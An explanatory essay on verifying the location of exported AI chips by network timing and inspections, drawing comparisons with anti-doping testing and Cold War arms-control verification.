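*Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses ways of locating chips. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise gave two reasons why diversion is hard to catch. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American officers have few chances to intercept a shipment. The designers also often don't sell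 directly to the companies that use the chips. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. If each of four transfers carried a 2% risk of diversion (an invented figure), smugglers would get almost 8% of the chips.

A seller in such a chain may know its own customer but not the next one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He wrote in his testimony for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Both statements could be true, because a smuggled chip may have changed hands several times since Nvidia sold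 it.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, measures smuggling by computing power instead. It estimates with 90% confidence that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

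These ranges are wide because researchers have to estimate total smuggling from the cases that have been discovered. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, and Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in this kind of evidence. The true total is about 600,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and about 3 million if 90% does. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that about 55% stays hidden, and its upper estimate implies about 81%. A rise in documented smuggling could mean either more smuggling or better detective work.

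### Five ways to locate a chip

BIS currently uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures to look for diversion. It also checks on some foreign buyers.

Feldgoise and colleagues considered five alternatives. An inspector can visit a data centre and examine the chips there. The owner can mail chips to an inspector or show them on video. Inventory software can record where the owner's chips are. A geolocation system can work out a chip's position from GPS signals, from the networks it connects to, or from the time it takes to respond to a message. CSET calls the timing method ping-based location verification, after the "ping" that one computer sends another to see whether it responds.

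The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to be useful, tampering is difficult, and the inspector can repeat the check later. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly describes video walkthroughs as cheaper than visits but easier to stage.

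### What a quick reply proves

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, so the signal covers the distance twice. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

100 × *t* kilometres

from the server.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 km of it. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A cautious regulator could instead calculate the limit using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. That would give 600 km, which still rules out China.

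A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less, because cables take indirect routes and networks get busy. A chip in the next street may take 30 milliseconds to reply, which would only place it within 3,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes most of South-East Asia and part of southern China. Pings can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted country, but they are poor at proving that it is in a forbidden one.

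Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports CSET's estimate that the accuracy is still only about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, but usually good enough for a rule about countries. Confirming the country is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to establish that a chip was still in Vietnam.

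The timing is useful only if the right chip sent the reply, so each chip has to sign its reply electronically. Nvidia says, according to Voltgrid News, that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports that its tracking tool uses. A chip also cannot reply until somebody installs it and switches it on. IAPS notes that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so a chip that does not reply may be in China or still in storage.

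Despite these limits, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to falsify than GPS and fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research suggesting that rolling out the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

### Pings and inspections compared

Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to find out which of the two qualifying methods, pings or inspections, would detect more diverted chips per dollar. For each scenario, they modelled how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario.

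The probability of detection depends on both how many chips are checked and how likely a check is to catch a diversion, which helps explain how this could happen. Pings may miss many diverted chips but can reach nearly all the chips in use, whereas an inspector is likely to notice a missing chip when visiting a data centre but can visit only a few.

In an invented example, 1 million exported chips should be spread equally across 1,000 data centres, but 2% are missing from each. A regulator with $2 million can either ping every chip or send inspectors to 100 of the centres.

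| | Pings | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips covered | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of noticing that a covered chip is missing | 20% | 90% |
| Missing chips found, out of 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Cost per missing chip found | $500 | $1,111 |

Pings are the better check here even though they detect only one in five missing chips. They would remain better at any detection rate above 9%.

CSET's 10 million scenarios are combinations of the researchers' assumptions, not observations, so running more of them doesn't help if the truth lies outside the range the researchers tried. How often smugglers would defeat the pings is especially uncertain, because no government has yet required them on a large scale. Cost per chip found also gives every diverted chip equal weight, though finding 4,000 chips that careless resellers have misplaced might do less for national security than finding 1,800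 that belong to one hidden supercomputer.

The two methods also work well together. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicions. IAPS suggests using signal delays as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

### Leads for investigators and costs for smugglers

Feldgoise claims two main benefits for location checks. They would generate leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and they would raise the cost of smuggling.

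The case for leads is fairly strong, because a flag can be useful even when it is often wrong. In the invented example, pings flagged 4,000 missing chips. Suppose they also falsely flagged 0.5% of the 980,000 chips that were in the right place, or 4,900 chips. About 45% of the flagged chips would then really be missing, compared with 2% of chips picked at random. That is a large improvement for an agency that can make only a few visits. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also argues for directing scarce enforcement staff to suspicious activity.

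Location checks could also benefit honest owners. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. A careless owner might also discover that a supplier or subsidiary had moved servers without a licence.

The check will produce fewer leads on anyone who prepares for it. Voltgrid News relays a warning that an adversary with enough resources could fake a chip's location. Pings may have met CSET's security criterion, but some adversaries may still be able to defeat them.

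The second benefit remains in this case, because defeating a check takes money and skill. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some smuggling but calls the amount "unknowable". The amount depends partly on whether smugglers pay once or for every chip. AI Frontiers mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months, or about $37,500 per chip. If a way to defeat the pings cost $10 million to develop (another invented figure), it would add about $1,250 to the cost of each of those chips, or about 3% of its value. For a smuggler with 100 chips, it would add $100,000 per chip, far more than each chip was worth.

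A fixed cost of concealment therefore drives out small smugglers first, as it probably did with small offshore depositors. This is a problem for BIS, because Feldgoise describes enforcement's broad aim as breaking up large smuggling rings, which can best afford the cost. The cost would be a better deterrent if it rose with the number of chips, so security features that smugglers have to defeat separately on each chip are worth more than features they need to defeat only once.

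### Who is using the chip

Even a perfect location check would miss a breach that doesn't involve moving a chip. A Chinese company can, for example, rent computing power from a data centre abroad and use it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases.

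Until recently such rentals were often lawful. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reported that BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is about 750 H100 chips on BIS's usual scale. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

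Enforcing this rule requires information about customers, and chip sellers have started to demand it from neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) described sellers who refused to supply neoclouds if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies. According to Faisal, Nvidia now also wants a neocloud's customer list before it allocates chips. Neoclouds write these lists themselves, and may not know who is behind a customer.

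Location checks could still make the rental rule more useful. If they made smuggling more expensive, some Chinese demand would probably shift to rented chips. That shift might help, because a data centre can cut off a customer found to be in breach, whereas American officials have no comparable way to stop someone in China from using a smuggled chip.

### Whether buyers will accept tracking

Tracking may also make foreign buyers suspicious. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and in Transformer's view, proposed American tracking laws added to their concern. Nvidia responded that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors, which are hidden ways for outsiders to disable or enter them.

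Timing a signal requires neither of these, as Transformer points out. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, adds that under the bill companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the fear that the US government would receive a constant feed of location data. It may not reassure a foreign buyer who objects to an American company holding the data, particularly if that company must by law report what it finds.

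It is unclear how much this would reduce sales. The effect may be small in China, since Tang and Tran found that access to the H200 did not appear to have changed the country's drive to develop its own chips. Buyers elsewhere have limited bargaining power while demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply. They would have more if a competitor offered comparable chips without tracking.

Nvidia seems willing to take the risk with some customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from servers and signal delays.

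Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The tool should help cooperative customers keep track of their chips. Whether it will also expose opportunists depends largely on how Nvidia treats customers who do not report.

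### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for the exported chips the Act covers. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody had diverted a chip, as far as practicable with the techniques available when the Act became law. The department could choose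 from about four kinds of mechanism, including pings and "periodic on-site audits".

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits may be predictable and wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Game-theory models of inspection from the 1960s support this advice. But "periodic" need not mean regular, so the department could require surprise visits without changing the bill. The objection applies less to pings because a server can send them often and at irregular times.

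In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, attacked the bill on other grounds, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this.

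Foster has an interest in the bill, but the account is plausible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require a location tool, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of delay-based verification on H100 chips. It therefore seems too strong to call the method "infeasible". Calling it "untested" is fairer, because a demonstration with cooperative owners does not show how the method would perform against smugglers.

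The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law soon is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July 2026 legislators were trying to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing condemned the effort, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill that month.

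If Congress passes the committee's version in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips that companies export or transfer under the new rules, so it would probably do little about the hundreds of thousands already in China.

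## Limiting how much a cheat can gain: the evidence from doping tests

Nobody yet knows how well location checks on AI chips would work against smugglers, but sports authorities have tested athletes for banned drugs for decades. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the anti-doping rules for most international sport, publishes the results.

Worldwide, 0.78% of samples tested positive in 2024, according to WADA figures cited by AFLD (2026), the French anti-doping agency. Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* gave a rate of 0.80% for 2023, from 288,865 samples. The rate has hardly changed in forty years. BBC's *Athletics drug-testing report a wake-up call, says Wada boss* reported a rate of 1% in the early 2010s, the same as in 1985.

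Some athletes have medical permission to use a banned drug, so a positive sample does not always mean a breach. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that authorities sanction 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes a year. If tests caught every doper, that rate would mean that fewer than one athlete in a hundred dopes. Anonymous surveys suggest that the true share is many times higher.

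### Asking athletes in secret

Few athletes would admit to doping if the admission could be traced to them. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) therefore used a method that hides each person's answer but still lets researchers estimate how many had doped. The researchers surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

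Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered a question about whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or no and could not tell which question it answered.

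Suppose 900 athletes take part. About 300 of them get the birthday question, and about 150 of those say yes. The other 600 get the doping question. If the researchers count 330 yeses in total, about 180 must be admissions of doping, so they estimate that 30% of athletes dope (180 ÷ 600).

An estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped, with margins of error of four to five percentage points. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of biological tests at the same events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen.

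Some athletes may have answered without reading the instructions. Someone who presses the buttons at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the true rate were 20% and three athletes in ten answered at random, the estimate would be 29%. Nearly 80% of athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 20% into an estimate of 43.6%. The Pan-Arab estimate is above 50%, so random answers would have lowered it. After trying many scenarios, the researchers concluded that at least 30% of athletes at the first event and 45% at the second had doped.

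### A second survey with lower figures

The researchers tried another method at both events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated from these answers that 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 10–33% and 2–19%.

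These lower figures come from a separate set of answers, as Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. Later writers have wrongly described them as a reanalysis of the first survey. At the World Championships the same athletes took both surveys, so the results there probably differ because of the methods.

The second method has a serious problem. It estimated that 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games used dietary supplements, whereas the first method and other studies of elite athletes give about 70%. Ulrich and colleagues suspect that athletes lost count of the true statements. When they allowed for undercounting, the same answers implied doping rates of at least 37% and 40%. But their model fitted the Pan-Arab data better than Petróczi's did and the World Championships data worse, so the fit does not show which model is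 right.

Petróczi and colleagues also note that most other surveys of elite sport give doping rates between 0 and 25%. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those surveys mostly covered less competitive events, where athletes may have had less reason to dope.

A doping rate anywhere from about 10% to 48% at the 2011 World Championships is consistent with at least one of the two surveys. I would not rely much on the 10.6% estimate for the Pan-Arab Games, because the same method did so badly on supplements.

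Sagoe and colleagues pooled 34 studies of competitive athletes and estimated that 14.1% of those in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 9–21%). The real uncertainty is larger, because an average of 29% of participants had not followed the instructions where researchers checked. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues cite an estimate of about 14% from athletes' blood profiles, which gives some independent support.

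Even 9% would be more than ten times the share of athletes whom authorities sanction. If 14% dope and 0.65% receive a sanction, authorities catch at most one doper in twenty each year. An athlete facing that average risk could dope for ten years and have about a 60% chance of not getting caught (0.95¹⁰).

### Who tests positive

That average covers large differences between athletes. A test can detect only certain substances, and usually only for a short time after use. A doper with expert advice is therefore much less likely to test positive than one who takes little care. An athlete who unknowingly swallows a contaminated supplement does nothing to conceal it.

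Suppose that 120 of 1,000 athletes dope with good advice and each has a 1% chance of testing positive. Another 20 who dope carelessly and 8 who take something contaminated each have a 25% chance. On average, about 8 of the 1,000 athletes test positive, which is close to the real worldwide rate. Only about one of those 8 is a well-advised doper, although well-advised dopers make up about four fifths of the athletes who took a banned substance.

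These numbers are invented, but the 2011 events fit the pattern. Tests at the Pan-Arab Games were seven times as likely to be positive as tests at the World Championships, yet the first survey found only slightly more doping at the Pan-Arab Games, and the second found less. Whichever survey is right, dopers at the Pan-Arab Games seem to have been easier to catch, perhaps because fewer of them had expert help. Testers may also have chosen which athletes to test differently at the two events.

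National rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025) reports that 260 of 7,113 samples in India were positive in 2024, or 3.7%. UKAD's *UK Anti-Doping concludes 2025 testing programme with over 8,400 tests conducted* reports that British testers found five positives in 2,151 tests in the last three months of 2025, or 0.2%. Indian athletes may dope more, but they may also get worse advice, or India's testers may choose their targets better.

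### Why WADA thought testing was failing

In 2012 WADA asked a working group led by its first president, Dick Pound, why testing caught so few dopers. Associated Press (2013) reported that the group mostly blamed "human and political factors" rather than the science. Governments had no incentive to catch their own nationals, and some testers faced threats and bribes. Sports bodies took "public, but false, comfort" from large numbers of predictable tests.

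Pound complained that the standards for anti-doping programmes measured quantity rather than effectiveness. A federation could carry out thousands of tests, catch almost nobody and still look diligent. The organisation that decided how hard to look for doping was often the one that a positive test would embarrass.

Houlihan (2018), in *The effectiveness of the World Anti Doping Agency*, reported that WADA had recently challenged the commitment to anti-doping of at least six of the top 30 countries in the Summer Olympic medals table, including Russia, Brazil and Spain.

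### What exposed Armstrong and the Russian programme

The American cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times before admitting to doping. His defenders often argued that he must be clean because he had passed more than 500 tests. Pound put the number above 300, while Inrng (2012), a cycling blog, citing the US Anti-Doping Agency's report, put it at no more than 200. Even 500 clean results would be weak evidence of innocence if a well-advised rider who doped could expect to pass nearly every test.

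Teammates did far more than tests to end Armstrong's career. According to *Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*, the US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 case rested on sworn testimony from 26 people, including 15 riders. Tests were still of some use, because the agency's evidence also included laboratory results, along with emails and payment records.

Insiders also exposed the Russian programme. Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, and the runner Yuliya Stepanova described organised doping on German television in 2014. Two years later Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, told American reporters about the state's role.

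A WADA commission investigated the first allegations and passed information to the French authorities. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, this led to the November 2015 arrests of Lamine Diack, the former president of the world athletics federation, and Gabriel Dollé, who had run its anti-doping department.

It would have been hard to get the same evidence just by testing more. British testers helped with testing in Russia from February 2016, but by late May they had failed to collect 73 of 455 samples. Another 736 tests never took place, mainly for lack of capacity to collect the samples.

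Famous cases probably make doping tests look less effective than they are, though. A rider who fails a test in their first season is unlikely to win enough to become famous, so the best-known dopers tend to be people whom tests missed.

### A limit on red blood cells

A test can also do some good without catching a doper, if it limits how much the doper can gain. Cycling tried this in the 1990s, when many riders were using EPO, a hormone that helps the blood carry oxygen by raising the number of red blood cells. No test for EPO existed then.

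In January 1997 the International Cycling Union, the sport's governing body, set a limit on haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that consists of red cells. A man above 50% or a woman above 47% could not race for two weeks. *The Health Tests*, published on the website of the union's then president (verbruggen.ch), stresses that this was a temporary health measure and not a punishment for doping.

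The 50% limit restricted how far riders could raise their haematocrit, but it also gave them a target. Canadian Cycling Magazine, summarising an official inquiry into the sport, reported that dopers treated the limit as permission to use EPO as long as they stayed below it. Riders with naturally low values could gain the most.

A cap can reduce harm even if it encourages more people to cheat. Suppose 30 of 100 riders dope and each gains 10 units of advantage, for a total of 300. If a cap reduces each doper's gain to 3 units but the number of dopers doubles, the total falls by 40%, to 180. However, the 30 new dopers run health risks they would otherwise have avoided.

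Limiting the gain also makes deterrence easier. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of getting caught was enough to deter a violator who stood to gain 1 and lose 9. If a cap reduces the gain to 0.3, a chance of about 3% is enough (0.3 ÷ 9.3). But small breaches are usually harder to detect, so the chance of getting caught may also fall below 3%. Some arms treaties similarly tolerate small violations as long as inspectors can detect large ones in time.

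### A limit for each athlete

Natural haematocrit varies from person to person, so a single limit for all athletes has to be high enough to allow for healthy athletes with high values. The athlete biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing athletes' blood values with their own earlier results.

An invented example shows the advantage of personal limits over a common one. Suppose that clean riders' haematocrit averages 44%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between riders but only 1.5 points between one rider's readings. A common limit of 50% is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2% of clean riders exceed it. A personal limit set 4.5 points above a rider's usual level is three standard deviations above it, so a clean rider exceeds it in only about 0.1% of readings.

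| Rider's usual haematocrit | Room below a common 50% limit | Room below a personal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| 44% | 6 points | 4.5 points |
| 48% | 2 points | 4.5 points |

The personal limit more than halves the largest possible gain and produces fewer false alarms. It is looser for riders with naturally high values, but they no longer lose out to rivals who started lower. The real passport uses several blood values, and Sagoe and colleagues warn that it is highly sensitive to other influences on the blood. Authorities use it mainly in endurance sports.

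### Did the passport reduce doping?

Riders told the official inquiry into cycling (Marty, Haas and Nicholson, 2015) that the passport had "made doping much harder". The inquiry concluded that doping was still widespread but brought smaller gains than at the height of EPO use, as road.cc reported. A working cap should have this effect, but the riders' accounts do not show how much smaller the gains had become. Riders may also have wanted to present their sport as cleaner than before.

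Other changes could explain part of the improvement. A urine test for EPO came before the passport, although Cyclingnews' *CIRC uncovers serious weaknesses in UCI anti-doping strategy* notes that some riders then returned to an older form of blood doping. The inquiry also thought that most remaining dopers were acting without their teams' knowledge. A rider working alone has less money and expertise than a team, and would probably gain less from doping even without a passport. But the passport may be one reason teams stopped organising doping.

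Blood values and race times are also hard to interpret. If riders' blood looks more normal, they may have stopped doping or kept its effects within their personal limits. Either would reduce the advantage from blood doping, but only the first would make the sport clean. Slower races could mean less doping, but weather, routes and tactics also affect speed, and better bicycles could hide a decline in doping.

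Evidence from other sports is no clearer. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in sports that the US agency considers high-risk than in others. It suggests that heavier testing may have held doping down in those sports. Alternatively, the agency's risk ratings may be poor, or athletes in high-risk sports may be less willing to admit to doping.

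Anti-doping authorities do not claim to have eliminated doping. WADA's president said in November 2026 that it could never be completely eliminated (Carveth 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). The following week, an anti-doping group in cycling said that doping was still present in the peloton (Kinsella 2026, *'Doping has not disappeared from the peloton'*).

### What clean athletes pay

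Most of the athletes burdened by testing are clean. American athletes in the highest-risk group must name an hour every day when testers can find them. USADA acknowledges in its 2024 annual report that athletes may find it "tedious and uncomfortable" to check every product they take and give urine samples to strangers. Athletes can also break the availability rules without taking anything. In the last quarter of 2025, British authorities confirmed ten such failures, twice the number of positive tests.

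Contamination is a more serious problem, because an innocent athlete can lose months or years of a short career. But if authorities accepted innocent explanations more readily, dopers would have more reason to offer them. In 2021 China's anti-doping agency decided that 23 swimmers had tested positive because of contamination and were not at fault. The dispute over WADA's handling of the cases led to an independent review, and WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) then considered how to tighten the rules.

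False accusations also weaken deterrence, as Avenhaus showed for inspections in general. Clean athletes still have much to gain from a check that limits the advantage rivals can get from doping. A small advantage is unfair, but a clean athlete who might overcome it with training or tactics has less reason to start doping.

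## Detecting large violations in time: agreements between states

Cycling's blood-cell limit restricted how much riders could gain from doping, though it did not stop them from doping. American officials took a similar view of arms control during the Cold War. They wanted to detect any Soviet violation of a nuclear treaty that was large enough to matter militarily, and to detect it early enough to respond, though they did not expect to catch every breach.

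### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The standard dates from the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the SALT treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, recounts how Harold Brown, then US secretary of defense, defended this standard to the Senate. Brown argued that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind" because any cheating useful enough to justify the political risk would be too big to hide.

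The double bind holds only if any violation large enough to matter is too large to hide. Both superpowers had so many weapons that this seemed a safe assumption. Ten secret missiles would make little difference between two countries with 2,000 each, but a large difference between two countries with 20 each. The same inspections may therefore be adequate for a treaty that limits large arsenals but inadequate for one that abolishes them.

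Even with large arsenals, the standard could permit alarmingly large violations. Krass discusses a 1984 proposal to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Under the proposal, verification was adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. A country might then produce 1% of the stockpile a year undetected, enough for at least 1,000 bombs. That might not have upset the military balance, but Brown warned that a president who accepted it would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

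Krass describes three schools of American opinion on verification. The "substantive" school cared mainly about militarily significant violations. The "legalistic" school thought every violation mattered, partly because a country that got away with small breaches might try larger ones. The "metaphysical" school presumed that the Soviet Union was cheating, and had a favourite saying: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The saying would be true even if the Soviet Union had hidden nothing, so no inspection could produce evidence against it, and no treaty could satisfy people who reasoned this way.

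In the 1980s the Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union might break treaties even where it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations would hurt the United States politically. They therefore wanted to detect smaller violations too. Krass dismissed the change as largely symbolic, and the Congressional Research Service also found the two standards quite similar in practice. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a former Reagan arms negotiator, defended the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of noticing a militarily meaningful Soviet deployment.

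The inspections did change, however. The SALT treaties relied mainly on satellites and other equipment outside the other side's territory. The INF Treaty of 1987 let inspectors work on American and Soviet soil and keep a permanent watch outside one missile assembly plant in each country. Only two years earlier, in the conclusion to the book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Krass had predicted that even routine monitoring of declared sites would come slowly.

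A change of government could also matter more than new evidence. Krass notes that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations gave excellent reports of Soviet compliance with SALT, while the Reagan administration emphatically rejected SALT on the same evidence.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how often each could send inspectors to suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not from technical experts, and each government knew that inspections also gave the other side opportunities to spy.

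An invented example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that sensors record 50 suspicious events a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that an on-site inspector always recognises a test. Three inspections of randomly chosen events have about a 28% chance of exposing at least one test, and seven have about a 55% chance. Reaching 90% would take 18 inspections.

Scientists can calculate such percentages, but they cannot determine which one is high enough. Krass points out that one government might demand a 90% chance of detecting a secret test, while another might think 30% enough to deter it. In the example, Khrushchev's three inspections would give a chance of almost 30%, and the seven Washington wanted would still fall far short of 90%.

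Technical uncertainty allowed both opponents and supporters of a test ban to argue their case. Daley describes a real but difficult way of hiding an underground test. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard the method would be to carry out and the consequences for a country that got caught.

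The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Because the negotiators refused to risk a few hidden tests, both countries remained legally free to conduct as many underground tests as they wanted, openly.

Brown made much the same point in the Senate in 1979. A senator who disliked the word "adequately" asked whether Mrs Brown would be happy to hear that her husband had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative.

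### What else inspectors can see

A check that a determined violator could defeat can still be useful to two states that want to keep an agreement. During the first 11 months of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, the United States made 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia made 17 in the United States. They also exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts saw this kind of cooperation as the main reason to continue monitoring after the earlier START treaty expired. Fifteen years of cooperation had shown that the two governments could settle questions about their most sensitive forces. Krass calls a state's willingness to declare its facilities and admit inspectors "an excellent sign" that it intends to comply.

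A refusal is harder to interpret, because a state with no forbidden weapons may have other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can respond with an arms race or a war, which would leave both worse off. They can save that cost by making a deal, but the first state may then be tempted to cheat. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, a deal can keep the first state honest when

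(*q* + *d* × (1 − *q*)) × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves, *G* is what the state gains from arming successfully, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by cheating, since the other state withdraws its concessions once it learns of the arming. The right side is what the cheating state can expect to gain.

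If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *c* is 1 and *q* is 10%, monitors need at least a 33% chance of noticing the attempt. If the state could arm twice as fast, raising *q* to 20%, they would need about an 88% chance.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. In reality, inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how strong the rest of the army is. The more they see, the more their own government could gain by attacking or by starting an arms race. A deal therefore requires enough openness to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. For example, if deterrence requires a 33% chance of detection, a deal is possible when the state can safely allow a 60% chance, but not when it can safely allow only 25%.

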